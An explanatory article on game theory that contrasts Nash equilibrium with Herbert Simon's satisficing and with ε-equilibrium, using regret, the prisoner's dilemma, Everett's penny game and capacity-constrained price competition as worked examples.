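# Satisficing and Epsilon-Equilibrium: How Tolerating Less Than the Best Payoff Changes Nash Equilibrium

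## Games, best replies and Nash equilibrium

Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which the American mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. A group of people are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing their own choice while the others kept theirs. Economists use the idea to analyse auctions, competition between firms and much else.

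If just one person could gain a penny by switching, the situation is not a Nash equilibrium, even if nobody involved would bother to switch for a penny. Two traditions relax this condition. The American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that people often accept an option that meets some standard without looking for the best one, which he called satisficing. Game theorists have also kept the best available payoff as the measure and let each player fall short of it by at most a fixed amount, written ε (epsilon), which gives the ε-equilibrium. The two ideas differ because a person can find an outcome good enough when they could have had far more, or be within a penny of the best available payoff and still be badly off.

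### The parts of a game

A game has players, each with a set of actions to choose from. In an example from *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), two people want to meet at a stadium with three gates, Yellow, Blue and Green. Each player chooses a gate without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that ranks the outcomes for one player, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. Here each player gets 1 if both pick the same gate and 0 otherwise.

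A strategy is a player's way of choosing an action. A pure strategy picks one action for certain, such as heading for Yellow. A player who tosses a coin to decide between Yellow and Blue is using a mixed strategy, which picks among actions with fixed probabilities. When chance is involved, players care about their expected payoff, which is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If one player tosses the coin and the other heads for Yellow, they meet half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 1/2. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, as in (coin toss, Yellow).

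### Best replies and equilibrium

A best reply, also called a best response, is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others are doing. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people can each go to a Bach concert or a Stravinsky concert. If both go to Bach, the first person gets a payoff of 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. So if the second person goes to Stravinsky, the first person's best reply is Stravinsky, which gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

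A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that one profile "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is then a profile that counters itself.

The concert game has two equilibria in pure strategies, both at Bach and both at Stravinsky, and a mixed one in which each person goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, the first person expects 2/3 from Bach (a payoff of 2, one time in three) and 2/3 from Stravinsky (a payoff of 1, two times in three), so changing strategy would not help, and the same is true for the second person. Both people do worse in this equilibrium than in either of the others. Nash pointed out that different equilibria of the same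 game can give a player different payoffs, except in two-person zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses.

As Osborne and Rubinstein stress, the definition of Nash equilibrium identifies profiles that are stable against a change by one player, but it does not explain how the players reached them. It also leaves out what two players might gain by changing strategies together.

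### Regret

To relax the condition one needs a measure of how far a player is from meeting it. The usual measure is regret, which in game theory is a quantity and has nothing to do with how anybody feels. Briest, Goldberg and Röglin (2008), in *Approximate Equilibria in Games with Few Players*, define it as the highest payoff a player could get by choosing a best reply, minus the payoff the player actually expects:

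regret of player i = (highest payoff i could get against the others' play) − (i's actual payoff)

In symbols, let s be the profile, s₋ᵢ the other players' part of it, and uᵢ player i's payoff. Then

regretᵢ(s) = maxₜ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s),

where t runs over all of player i's strategies. Regret is never negative, since the player's present strategy is among those that t runs over. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero, and Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, accordingly search for approximate equilibria by making the larger of two players' regrets as small as they can.

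To find a player's regret, it is enough to compare their payoff with the payoffs of their pure strategies, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of its pure strategies' payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them. Nash (1951) used this fact in *Non-Cooperative Games* to show that a profile is an equilibrium if and only if every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability is a best reply. The two conditions are no longer equivalent when players tolerate a shortfall, because a player's average shortfall can be within the tolerance even if one of their actions falls short by more. For example, a player who takes an action 5 short of the best with probability 0.01, and a best action otherwise, has a regret of only 0.05.

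In a game from Osborne and Rubinstein, two partners each choose how much effort to put into a joint project. A partner who puts in effort a when the other puts in b gets a(c + b) − a², where c is a positive constant. The best reply to b is (c + b)/2, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose c. Suppose c = 10 and payoffs are in dollars. Against a partner who puts in 10, an effort of 10 earns $100 and an effort of 9.9 earns $99.99. The profile (9.9, 10) is therefore not an equilibrium, because the first partner has a regret of one cent, even though the profile is close to the equilibrium and pays almost the same.

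In the traveler's dilemma, by contrast, a small gain from deviating can rule out an outcome that is much better for both players. Two travelers each name a whole number of dollars from 180 to 300. Each receives the lower of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, the person who named the higher one pays $5 to the person who named the lower one. If both name 300, either could switch to 299 and collect $304, so each has a regret of $4. Undercutting by $1 also gains $4 at every other matching pair above 180, and when the numbers differ, the person who named the higher one gains $5 by matching the lower one. The only pure Nash equilibrium is therefore (180, 180), which gives each traveler $120 less than (300, 300).

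### The prisoner's dilemma

Later sections mostly use the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game's discovery is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. Police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent.

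The two actions are usually called "cooperate" (stay silent) and "defect" (confess). *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so a cooperating Row has a regret of 3 − 2 = 1. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so a cooperating Row again has a regret of 0 − (−1) = 1. Defecting is the best reply in both cases and has a regret of 0. The game is symmetric, so the same numbers hold for Column.

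Mixed strategies add no equilibria. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so a player who cooperates with probability p has a regret of p. Both regrets are zero only when neither player ever cooperates, so mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. It is also a poor outcome, since each player has zero regret but a payoff of 0, whereas mutual cooperation gives each a regret of 1 and a payoff of 2. Regret compares a player's payoff with the best that player could have got by changing only their own strategy, so it does not measure how well either player is doing.

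With these particular payoffs, a cooperator's regret is the same in both columns. In general, it is the gain from defecting against a cooperator in one column and against a defector in the other, and the two gains can differ. Their size can also vary between games. The second example in Nash's 1951 paper has the same order of payoffs and the same equilibrium as the table. In it, mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection −1 each, a lone defector 10 and a lone cooperator −10, so a cooperator's regret is 9. A tolerance wide enough for cooperation in one of these games would be far too narrow in the other.

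Even within one game, the size of a regret depends on the units. If we add 1 to every payoff in the table and divide the result by 4, payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the cooperator's regret becomes 0.25, but the players' preferences stay the same. Briest and colleagues keep payoffs between 0 and 1 because otherwise anyone could make a regret look large or small by rescaling.

Decent people might cooperate in the dilemma, but that does not make cooperation a best reply in the game above. Osborne and Rubinstein observe that someone who would feel guilty about defecting on a cooperator may prefer mutual cooperation to being the lone defector. If both players have this preference, the payoffs are different, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the new game without any tolerance. A player who tolerates a regret of 1, by contrast, would still prefer the payoff of 3 but accepts 1 less.

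Nash himself seems to have allowed for approximate equilibrium play. Flood's report on the hundred-round experiment reproduces comments in which Nash described human players as playing an "approximation" to an equilibrium strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this remark with ε-equilibrium.

### What Nash's theorem guarantees

Nash proved that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players who each have finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The 1951 version of the proof uses regret, though Nash did not use the word. At any profile, a player's regret for a pure strategy is the amount the player would gain by switching to it, or zero if switching would not help. The proof defines a rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards the strategies with positive regret, by adding each regret to that strategy's probability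 and rescaling the results to sum to one. The rule maps every profile to a profile and is continuous, meaning that small changes in the input make small changes in the output. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, then implies that the rule leaves at least one profile unchanged.

Such a profile is an equilibrium. Each player uses at least one pure strategy whose payoff is no higher than the player's average payoff, so that strategy's gain is zero. If another of the player's strategies had a positive gain, the rescaling would reduce the weight on the first strategy and change the profile. The profile does not change, so every gain is zero, and so is every player's regret.

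The theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium in pure strategies, and some very simple games have none. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 if the coins match, the other wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. At each of the four pure profiles, the loser could have won by showing the other side, and so has a regret of 1. The equilibrium is for both players to show each side with probability 1/2, since each then wins half the time whichever side they show.

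Games with no pure Nash equilibrium are not rare. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *Pure ε-equilibrium in random games*, cite a known result about games whose payoffs are independent random draws from a continuous distribution. As the number of players grows, the probability that such a game has a pure Nash equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so over a third of random games with many players have none. They also note two complaints in the literature about using mixed equilibria instead, that mixed equilibria predict play badly in many games and that there is no satisfactory account of how players would come to adopt them.

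The restriction to finite games matters as well. If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium of any kind, because a player can always improve their chances by going higher. Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when one exists. Li and Li recount that, even with two players, the problem is PPAD-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which researchers know no fast general method and doubt that there is one.

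### Three standards for an acceptable reply

Every relaxation in this literature widens the acceptable-reply set, meaning the strategies a player is content to use given what the others play. For Nash equilibrium, this set contains only best replies. A payoff target, or aspiration level, admits any strategy whose payoff reaches it, however much more the player could have had. ε-equilibrium admits any strategy whose regret, the gap between its payoff and that of a best reply, is at most ε. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2024) uses rank and admits a player's k best strategies, however large the gaps between their payoffs.

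## Satisficing: Simon's account of choosing what is good enough

The payoff target is the standard Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s, after years of studying how organisations make decisions. His doubts about the textbook account of choice began in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together, and their heads kept disagreeing over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics books, they should have balanced the two until an extra dollar did equal good in either use. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that they could not do this because nobody could measure what either kind of spending achieved. They also disagreed about what a playground was for. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, and the other saw it as a place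 where children could play under adult guidance.

In the textbook account of choice, a person knows every option and its possible consequences, can assign a payoff to each consequence, and picks the option that comes out best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence of people doing these calculations when a choice is at all complicated, and he proposed a simpler procedure. The paper does not use the word "satisficing" or the term "bounded rationality", now the usual name for his whole approach. According to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the research that followed, Simon introduced "satisficing" in a 1956 article that showed how a creature with very limited mental powers could survive by this method. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) traces "bounded rationality" to a 1957 book.

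### The 1955 model

The model starts with a set of options and the smaller set of them that the person considers. Each option can lead to one or more outcomes, and each outcome has a payoff. Simon noted that the payoff table of a game has the same structure. Each row is one of the first player's options, and the cells in that row are its possible outcomes, which depend on what the other player does.

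He then reduced the payoffs to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Any price of at least $15,000 has a payoff of 1, and any lower price has a payoff of 0. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

Simon gave two answers to the objection that a seller who would be happy with $16,000 would still rather have $25,000. First, offers for a house often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so she never chooses directly between $16,000 and $25,000. Second, two payoff values can be a fair approximation when extra money quickly loses its worth to the person. The second answer depends on the person's tastes and fails for a seller who needs every dollar.

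With two-valued payoffs, a person first picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes and then looks for an option whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose Row does not know what Column will do and wants a payoff of at least 0. Defecting leads to 3 or 0, which are both satisfactory, while cooperating leads to 2 or −1, so Row defects. If Row wants at least 1, neither action is satisfactory, because each could lead to a payoff below 1. If Row would settle for −1, both actions are satisfactory. The rule is cautious because an option passes exactly when its worst possible payoff reaches the target.

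Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* contained less cautious versions of the rule. It stated the target directly, as a payoff of at least some constant k, and let a person accept an option if its average payoff reaches k or if the chance of a payoff below k is small enough. Unlike the two-step rule, these versions need probabilities.

The two-step rule also reduces the information a person needs. She may start with only a rough idea of where each option leads, and can concentrate on those that might lead to a satisfactory outcome. Once she finds one that certainly does, nothing further she could learn would improve her choice, because the model ignores differences between satisfactory outcomes. Simon thought that chess players work like this in the middle of a game, looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies. He estimated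 that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but in two positions he tried, he needed to examine fewer than 100. Simon's own analysis of two positions is weak evidence about chess players in general, but it shows how much work a player can save by searching for a good enough move.

Simon also compared satisficing with linear programming, a method of planning under limits expressed as linear inequalities. A feasible plan stays within the limits, and an optimal plan is the feasible plan with the highest payoff. Suppose a factory makes x units of one product and y of another. It has 100 workers and 150 tons of steel, so x + y ≤ 100 and 2x + y ≤ 150, and it earns 3x + 2y. The optimal plan is to make 50 of each, which earns 250. A manager who would be satisfied with 200 can add the inequality 3x + 2y ≥ 200 and look for any plan that meets all three inequalities, such as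 making 40 of each. As Simon observed, the payoff target is then one more limit, and the manager need not find out whether another plan would earn more. The manager could find the optimum by repeating the test with higher and higher targets until no plan passes, but satisficing avoids that repetition. Simon added that the target must be set "reasonably".

### When no option passes, or several do

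Simon said that his procedure does not guarantee that a solution exists or that it is unique. For example, there may be no buyer at $15,000, and many plans earn the factory 200.

Simon assumed that people examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one, even if others would also pass. This determines which offer the house seller accepts, because buyers arrive in some order. Nobody has a theory of the order in which chess players consider moves, so the assumption does not settle which move a player will choose, and a player who finds one forced checkmate seldom looks for another. Satisficing may describe actual choices better than optimising does, but it predicts less, as Simon later acknowledged in *Satisficing*, his entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2018 edition).

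Simon's 1955 paper offers two remedies when a person finds no satisfactory option. One is to adjust the aspiration level, which rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Suppose the house seller holds out for $15,000 and receives offers of $13,600, $14,100 and $13,800. She lowers her price to $14,000 and sells when the next buyer offers $14,050. If she keeps lowering the price by at least some minimum amount, she must eventually reach a level that somebody will pay. Raising the aspiration level reduces the number of satisfactory options, and Simon expected this to lead to a nearly unique solution.

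In this example the seller accepts $50 less than an offer she has already refused. Artinger and colleagues attribute to Simon, in his later years, the remark that "best so far" sums up satisficing better than "good enough". With a fixed target, the first offer to reach it is the best so far, because all the earlier ones fell short. Once the target has dropped, the accepted offer may not be the best so far, as in this example.

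The other remedy is to keep the target and consider more options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the chances. They were reluctant to choose from his list and tried to invent safer alternatives. He thought more persistent people would widen the search and less persistent people would settle for less. Widening the search works only if a satisfactory option exists outside the set already considered. Most people presumably do some of both, and Simon did not offer a formula for how much of each.

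Artinger and colleagues describe used-car dealers who follow the falling-target procedure closely. In Artinger and Gigerenzer's study of online sales, nearly all the dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors waited less time before cutting. This practice explains why two nearly identical cars on the same lot can have different prices, since one has been there longer. An equilibrium model could match the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but it could not predict how a dealer changes the price of a particular car.

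### Is satisficing just optimising with search costs?

Many economists accept that people stop searching early but think this is consistent with optimisation. Searching takes time and money, so a person who takes both into account may do best by choosing an early, decent option. On this view, the satisficer is maximising and the target comes from a calculation.

Simon supplied the calculation himself, in the appendix to the 1955 paper. A seller sets an acceptance price each day and takes the highest offer she receives if it exceeds that price. Let dₖ be her price for day k. Let Pₖ be the probability that the house sells on day k if it is still on the market, and let Eₖ be the amount she expects to receive on that day, counting a day without a sale as zero. Her expected sale price is then

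E₁ + (1 − P₁)E₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)E₃ + …

and the problem is to choose the daily prices that make this sum as large as possible. Raising one day's price slightly makes a difference only if the best offer that day is right at the old price. In that case she gives up the offer and gets whatever waiting brings. So the best acceptance price for any day equals the expected sale price if she does not sell that day and sets her later prices optimally. To find the prices, she fixes a last day on which she will certainly sell and works backwards.

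Suppose that one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the seller must take whatever she gets on the third day. She expects $15,000 on that day, so on the second day she should accept $15,000 or more. Half the time the second offer is that high, and such offers average $17,500. Otherwise she waits and expects $15,000. Before the second offer arrives she therefore expects $16,250, so on the first day she should accept $16,250 or more. Her lowest acceptable price falls from $16,250 to $15,000, and on the third day she takes any offer. To an observer, she would look like a satisficer with a falling aspiration level.

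In 1961 the economist George Stigler published an influential account of search, in which the buyer of a second-hand car keeps looking until the cost of further search equals its expected benefit. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Stigler had poured search "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". But the best way to search is often to set a target. *Satisficing*, a 1975 paper by the economist Roy Radner, explains a standard case: a person who pays a constant cost for each new offer, and knows the probabilities of the offers, does best by accepting the first one that reaches a fixed level. In the example above, without the deadline but with a cost of $200 for each offer, that level is $18,000. The next offer has a one-in-five chance of beating $18,000, by $1,000 on average, so its expected gain is $200, equal to its cost.

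The same arithmetic gives a level of $15,000 if each offer costs $1,250. A seller who holds out for $15,000 because it seems a decent price therefore stops at the same moment as an optimiser who pays $1,250 per offer, and an economist who saw only the sale could not tell them apart. An economist who is free to choose the search cost can describe a great many targets as optimal after the fact. Artinger and colleagues conclude that outcomes alone cannot show whether people use aspiration levels, so researchers have to look at how people search and when they stop.

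Simon did not dispute the calculation but replied that the seller could not perform it. She can follow an acceptance price knowing only the current offer, but to calculate the best acceptance price she needs almost complete information about the chances of every offer on every later day. A seller without that information will start high, watch the offers, and adjust her price until she gets one she accepts, "without ever making probability calculations". Simon made a similar point about persistence. If we could measure both the payoff and the cost of finding new options in money, we could speak of an optimal amount of persistence, but in general people do not know these costs.

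This reply is partly open to challenge, because some optimal rules need very little information. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should interview about the first 37 percent without hiring anyone, then hire the first candidate who is better than all of them. Artinger and colleagues count this as a satisficing rule, with the best of the early candidates as the target. The employer needs to know how many candidates there are, but nothing about how good candidates tend to be. The goal is unusual, though, because it treats hiring the second-best candidate as no better than hiring the worst. According to their survey, other goals, such as hiring as good a candidate as possible on average, call for a shorter search.

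Radner raised a different objection to the claim that satisficing is optimal search under another name. In some fairly simple search problems, the optimal policy has no aspiration level, not even one that changes with past observations, so a person who uses one cannot be searching optimally. Radner also noticed that a person could try to improve the method of searching, then the method of improving it, and so on, so the theorist must at some point stop assuming that people optimise. According to the survey, the economist John Conlisk made a version of the same objection about thinking, since if calculating takes effort, working out how much to calculate does too.

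In his Nobel lecture, Simon conceded that choice with an adjustable aspiration level might, in the long run, be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs included. The important point for him was that the satisficer gets there with a reasonable amount of calculation. The search-cost argument is therefore strongest as a description of the choices people eventually make after long experience of the offers. It is much weaker as an account of how a person selling a first house arrives at a price.

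Simon still thought optimising could be useful. In his lecture, he distinguishes two ways to satisfice, finding the optimum for a simplified world or finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and says that neither is better in general. His example of the first is his work with three colleagues on how a company should adjust production and employment when demand fluctuates. The exact problem was too hard to solve, so they assumed that all costs are quadratic, meaning that they grow with the square of the quantities involved. The best rule is then a simple linear one, and the company needs to know only the average of its future sales, not the whole range of possibilities. This rule is optimal under that assumption but at best satisfactory for an actual company.

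### Satisficing under risk and under uncertainty

Artinger and colleagues argue that Simon's paper gave rise to two lines of research that have had little to do with each other. One deals with risk, where a person knows all the options, all the possible outcomes and how likely they are. In some of these studies there is no search, and the researcher builds a target into the payoffs. An early model by Karl Borch, for example, describes a decision maker who wants to make bankruptcy as unlikely as possible, which amounts to maximising the average of a payoff that is 1 for staying solvent and 0 for going bankrupt. The house-selling appendix and the theory of optimal search also belong to this line. Since the best choice can be calculated, a person who stops at a target without calculating it can only do as well or worse.

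The other line deals with problems for which nobody can calculate the best choice, either because people cannot list everything that might happen, which the survey calls uncertainty, or because they could in principle but the list is far too long, as in chess. The survey finds that simple rules with thresholds often do as well as complicated methods on these problems, and sometimes better. Marketing staff, for instance, often predict that customers will buy again if they have bought within a certain number of days. In a comparison across 60 datasets by Artinger and others, a rule of this kind predicted future events better than more complex statistical models that used more of the data. This is because a complicated model has many quantities to estimate, and with little data it fits chance patterns in the sample. The advantage of the simple rule shrinks as data accumulate, and another comparison,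 across 63 datasets, found that it eventually disappears.

Much of this evidence concerns prediction, which is quite different from a seller deciding whether to accept an offer, and a good share of it comes from the survey's own authors. The distinction is still useful for games. In a small payoff table like the prisoner's dilemma, both players know every option and every payoff, and working out the best reply to a given action takes a moment, so a player who settles for less needs some reason other than the difficulty of the calculation. Simon's reason applies in full in chess, or against opponents whose behaviour is hard to guess.

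### Two readings of "good enough"

Under Simon's 1953 condition, an option is good enough if its payoff is at least k, a level set in advance. An option can also be called good enough if it is close to the best one. Simon's defence of two-valued payoffs as an approximation suggests this second meaning, as does his idea of finding the optimum for a simplified world, but he did not say how close an option would have to be.

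In a single decision with a known best payoff, the two readings are equivalent. If the best price the house could fetch is $20,000, a seller who accepts $15,000 or more also accepts anything within $5,000 of the best. The readings differ when the best price changes. If it rises to $30,000, the seller with a fixed level still accepts $15,000, while the seller with a fixed distance refuses anything under $25,000. If it drops to $12,000, the seller with a fixed level refuses every buyer, while the seller with a fixed distance accepts $7,000.

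If there is a best option, a standard that accepts anything within a fixed distance of the best payoff always accepts at least that option. It therefore avoids the existence problem that Simon solved with falling aspirations, although several options may still pass. However, the chooser must know, at least roughly, what the best payoff is, and Simon's house seller does not. She can compare the first offer with $15,000 without knowing anything about later offers. In a game, a player's best payoff depends on what the other players do, so a standard based on distance shifts whenever they change their play, while a fixed level does not.

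## Epsilon-equilibrium: staying within a fixed distance of the best reply

An ε-equilibrium holds every player to the distance standard at once. A strategy profile s is an ε-equilibrium if no player has a regret above ε, where ε is zero or some positive number that the analyst fixes beforehand. In the notation of the first section, this means that

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) − ε

for every player i and every strategy t that player i could use instead. With ε = 0 this is Nash's condition. In the joint project from the first section, efforts of 9.9 and 10 miss Nash's condition by one cent, and they form an ε-equilibrium for any tolerance of a cent or more.

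In a game with infinitely many strategies, a player may have no best reply, because for every strategy there is a slightly better one. The payoffs can still get arbitrarily close to a ceiling without reaching it, and regret is then the difference between that ceiling and the player's payoff.

### Everett's penny game

Hugh Everett ran into this situation in *Recursive Games* (Everett, 1955), which studies games that move from one position to another and pay out only if they reach an end. Participants at a Princeton conference discussed the paper in 1955, and it came out in print in 1957.

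One of the games is a variant of matching pennies. One player hides a penny, heads up or tails up, and the other guesses which. If the guesser wrongly says tails, they play another round. Otherwise the game ends. If play continues forever, nobody wins anything.

| | Penny is heads up | Penny is tails up |
|---|---|---|
| **Guess heads** | guesser wins the penny | game ends, guesser wins nothing |
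| **Guess tails** | play another round | guesser wins the penny |

The guesser can lose only by saying heads. But if she always says tails, she wins nothing against a hider who always chooses heads, because the game never ends. So she has to say heads sometimes. Suppose she does so with probability 0.01 in every round. Against a hider who always chooses heads, she is certain to win eventually, though it takes 100 rounds on average. Against a hider who chooses tails, she wins at once with probability 0.99. Mixing heads and tails does not help the hider, because in whichever round the game ends, she wins with probability at least 0.99. If she says heads with probability 0.001 instead, she wins with probability at least 0.999, but the game may last ten times as long.

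She can't guarantee a payoff of exactly 1. If she never says heads, the hider can choose heads in every round. Otherwise, there is a first round in which she says heads with some positive probability p, and the hider can choose heads until that round and tails in it. She then loses with probability p.

The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium the guesser would have to get 1, because with any less she could switch to a strategy that guarantees her more. But every strategy of hers has a reply that holds her below 1, so a hider who was losing the whole penny would switch to it. With a tolerance of 0.01, the game does have equilibria. If the guesser says heads with probability 0.01, she gets at least 0.99 whatever the hider does, and she could never get more than 1. The hider loses what she gets, so neither player could gain more than 0.01 by switching.

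The guesser's strategy has to change with the tolerance. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (2010) recounts Everett's general result for games of this family. For any ε > 0, the player trying to reach a winning position has a strategy that depends only on the current position and guarantees the value of the game to within ε. Everett's examples showed that sometimes no single strategy works for every ε.

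Asadi, Brice and Henzinger (2026), in *Beyond Optimality*, examine the same game with a snowball. One player waits behind a rock and wants to run home dry, and the other decides in each round whether to throw. The thrower corresponds to the hider in the pennies version. In their strategy for him, he secretly tosses a coin before the game. On one result he chooses heads in every round, and on the other he picks heads or tails with equal chances in each round. A guesser who never says heads wins only half the time, and one who ever says heads runs some risk of losing, but she can bring her chance of winning as close to 1 as she likes. She therefore has no best reply to this hider, though she has an ε-best reply for every positive ε.

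Some infinite games have no ε-equilibrium when ε is small. In the game where two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, either player can answer the other's strategy with a number large enough to win almost certainly. In an ε-equilibrium each player would therefore have to win with probability at least 1 − ε. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so there is no ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/2. Everett's game differs because the two players' demands are compatible in the limit.

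### Radner's satisfied firms

Everett needed the tolerance because the exact payoff was unattainable, but economists adopted it for another reason. Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, assumed that competing firms are "satisfied to get close to (but not necessarily achieve) their optimal responses". Under that assumption, firms can sustain a cartel in a market that lasts for a long but finite time, as a later section shows. Radner had published *Satisficing* five years earlier, so he probably chose the word "satisfied" deliberately. His firms, however, judge a payoff by its distance from the best reply, while Simon's house seller judges it against a fixed level.

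The economist David Levine (2012) writes in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* that economics absorbed Simon's idea of satisficing partly through approximate optimisation, a practice he says is older than either Simon or Radner. For example, even the smallest wheat trader could raise the price slightly by holding back some wheat, but the textbook theory of competitive markets treats traders as having no influence on the price, on the assumption that nobody would bother for a few cents.

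### Price competition with limited capacity

The wheat trader takes the market price as given. When firms set their own prices, a pure Nash equilibrium may not exist, but an approximate one can if firms tolerate less than the best payoff. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and each can make at most 40 units. At a price of p dollars, customers want 100 − p units. They buy from the cheaper firm first, which leaves the other firm with the demand at its own price minus the cheaper firm's sales. If the prices are equal, the firms split the sales.

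At $20 customers want exactly the 80 units the firms can make, and each firm earns $800. But if one firm raises its price to $30 while the other stays at $20, it still sells 100 − 30 − 40 = 30 units and earns $900. At any common price above $20 both firms have spare capacity and either can sell more by charging slightly less, while at any common price below $20 both sell out and either can charge more. If the prices differ, either the cheaper firm is selling out and can raise its price slightly, or the more expensive firm is selling nothing and can undercut the other. So no pair of prices is an equilibrium.

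Now suppose both firms charge $22.50. Customers want 77.5 units, so each firm sells 38.75 and earns about $871.88. A firm that charged slightly less would sell all 40 of its units for just under $900, and one that raised its price to $30 would earn exactly $900. Each firm's regret is therefore about $28, or 3 percent of what it could earn. If neither firm would reprint its price list for $28, both can keep charging $22.50.

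Economists call this kind of market a Bertrand–Edgeworth model, after the two nineteenth-century writers who started the analysis. Dixon (1987), in *Approximate Bertrand Equilibria in a Replicated Industry*, allowed almost any costs, including fixed capacity, provided the cost of an extra unit does not fall as output rises. In the example above, $20 becomes an exact equilibrium with four such firms and twice the customers. Dixon showed that adding firms and customers in this way does not produce an exact pure equilibrium if the cost of an extra unit rises smoothly with output. The only candidate is then the competitive price, at which firms want to sell just what customers want to buy. At that price a firm makes no profit on its last unit. If it raises its price a little, it earns more on everything it still sells and loses only units that were earning almost nothing. This argument works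 for any number of firms above one.

The gain from deviating does shrink as the industry grows. Suppose firms have no capacity limits and producing x units costs a firm x²/4 dollars. The competitive price is again $20, and each firm sells 40 units for a profit of $400. With two firms, the best deviation gains $320. With 20 firms and ten times as many customers, it gains $11.43, and with 200 firms and 100 times as many customers, it gains 15 cents. Dixon proved that for any positive ε, an ε-equilibrium exists once the industry is large enough.

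The theorem depends on how customers share the cheap units. Both examples assume that everybody gets an equal share, so when one firm among many raises its price, each customer is only slightly short and will pay only slightly more for the rest. If the cheaper firms instead serve customers in order of arrival, some customers get nothing, and the firm that raised its price faces no competition for them. Their number does not depend on the size of the industry, so in the example with rising costs, the gain from leaving the competitive price is about $711 whether there are two firms or two thousand. Shops ration in both ways, as Dixon remarks, so a large market alone does not guarantee that a small tolerance is enough.

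Identical firms do have mixed equilibria in these markets. Dixon finds them implausible because a firm can change its price at any time, so a firm that randomly drew an unlucky price would change it.

### Close in payoff, close in action

Dixon also distinguishes two meanings of "approximate". An ε-equilibrium requires each player's payoff to be near the best available, but one could instead require each player's action to be near the best one. An action can meet one requirement without meeting the other. In the capacity example, against a rival charging $22.50, prices of $22.49 and $30 earn within 50 cents of each other. In the traveler's dilemma, naming 300 against 300 is only a dollar away from the best reply but earns $4 less.

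Whether an ε-equilibrium exists can also depend on whether players may randomise. Every finite game has one in mixed strategies, because Nash's theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium. Some games have none in pure strategies when ε is small. In matching pennies, for example, no pure profile is an ε-equilibrium if ε is below 1, the difference between the payoffs for winning and losing.

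### Putting ε on a scale

The size of a regret depends on the units of payoff, so readers can't interpret "0.01-equilibrium" until the author says what payoffs of 0 and 1 stand for. Different players' payoffs also have no common unit, so someone must choose one before applying a single ε to all players.

On the usual scale from 0 to 1, ε is a fraction of the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs, so an action nobody would choose can distort it. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma table gains a third action, burning down one's own house, which gives that player −97 and the other player 0. A cooperator still gives up 1 by not defecting, but payoffs now run from −97 to 3 instead of −1 to 3, so the cooperator's rescaled regret drops from 0.25 to 0.01. Mutual cooperation then counts as an ε-equilibrium even at a tolerance of 0.01, which looked strict before the change.

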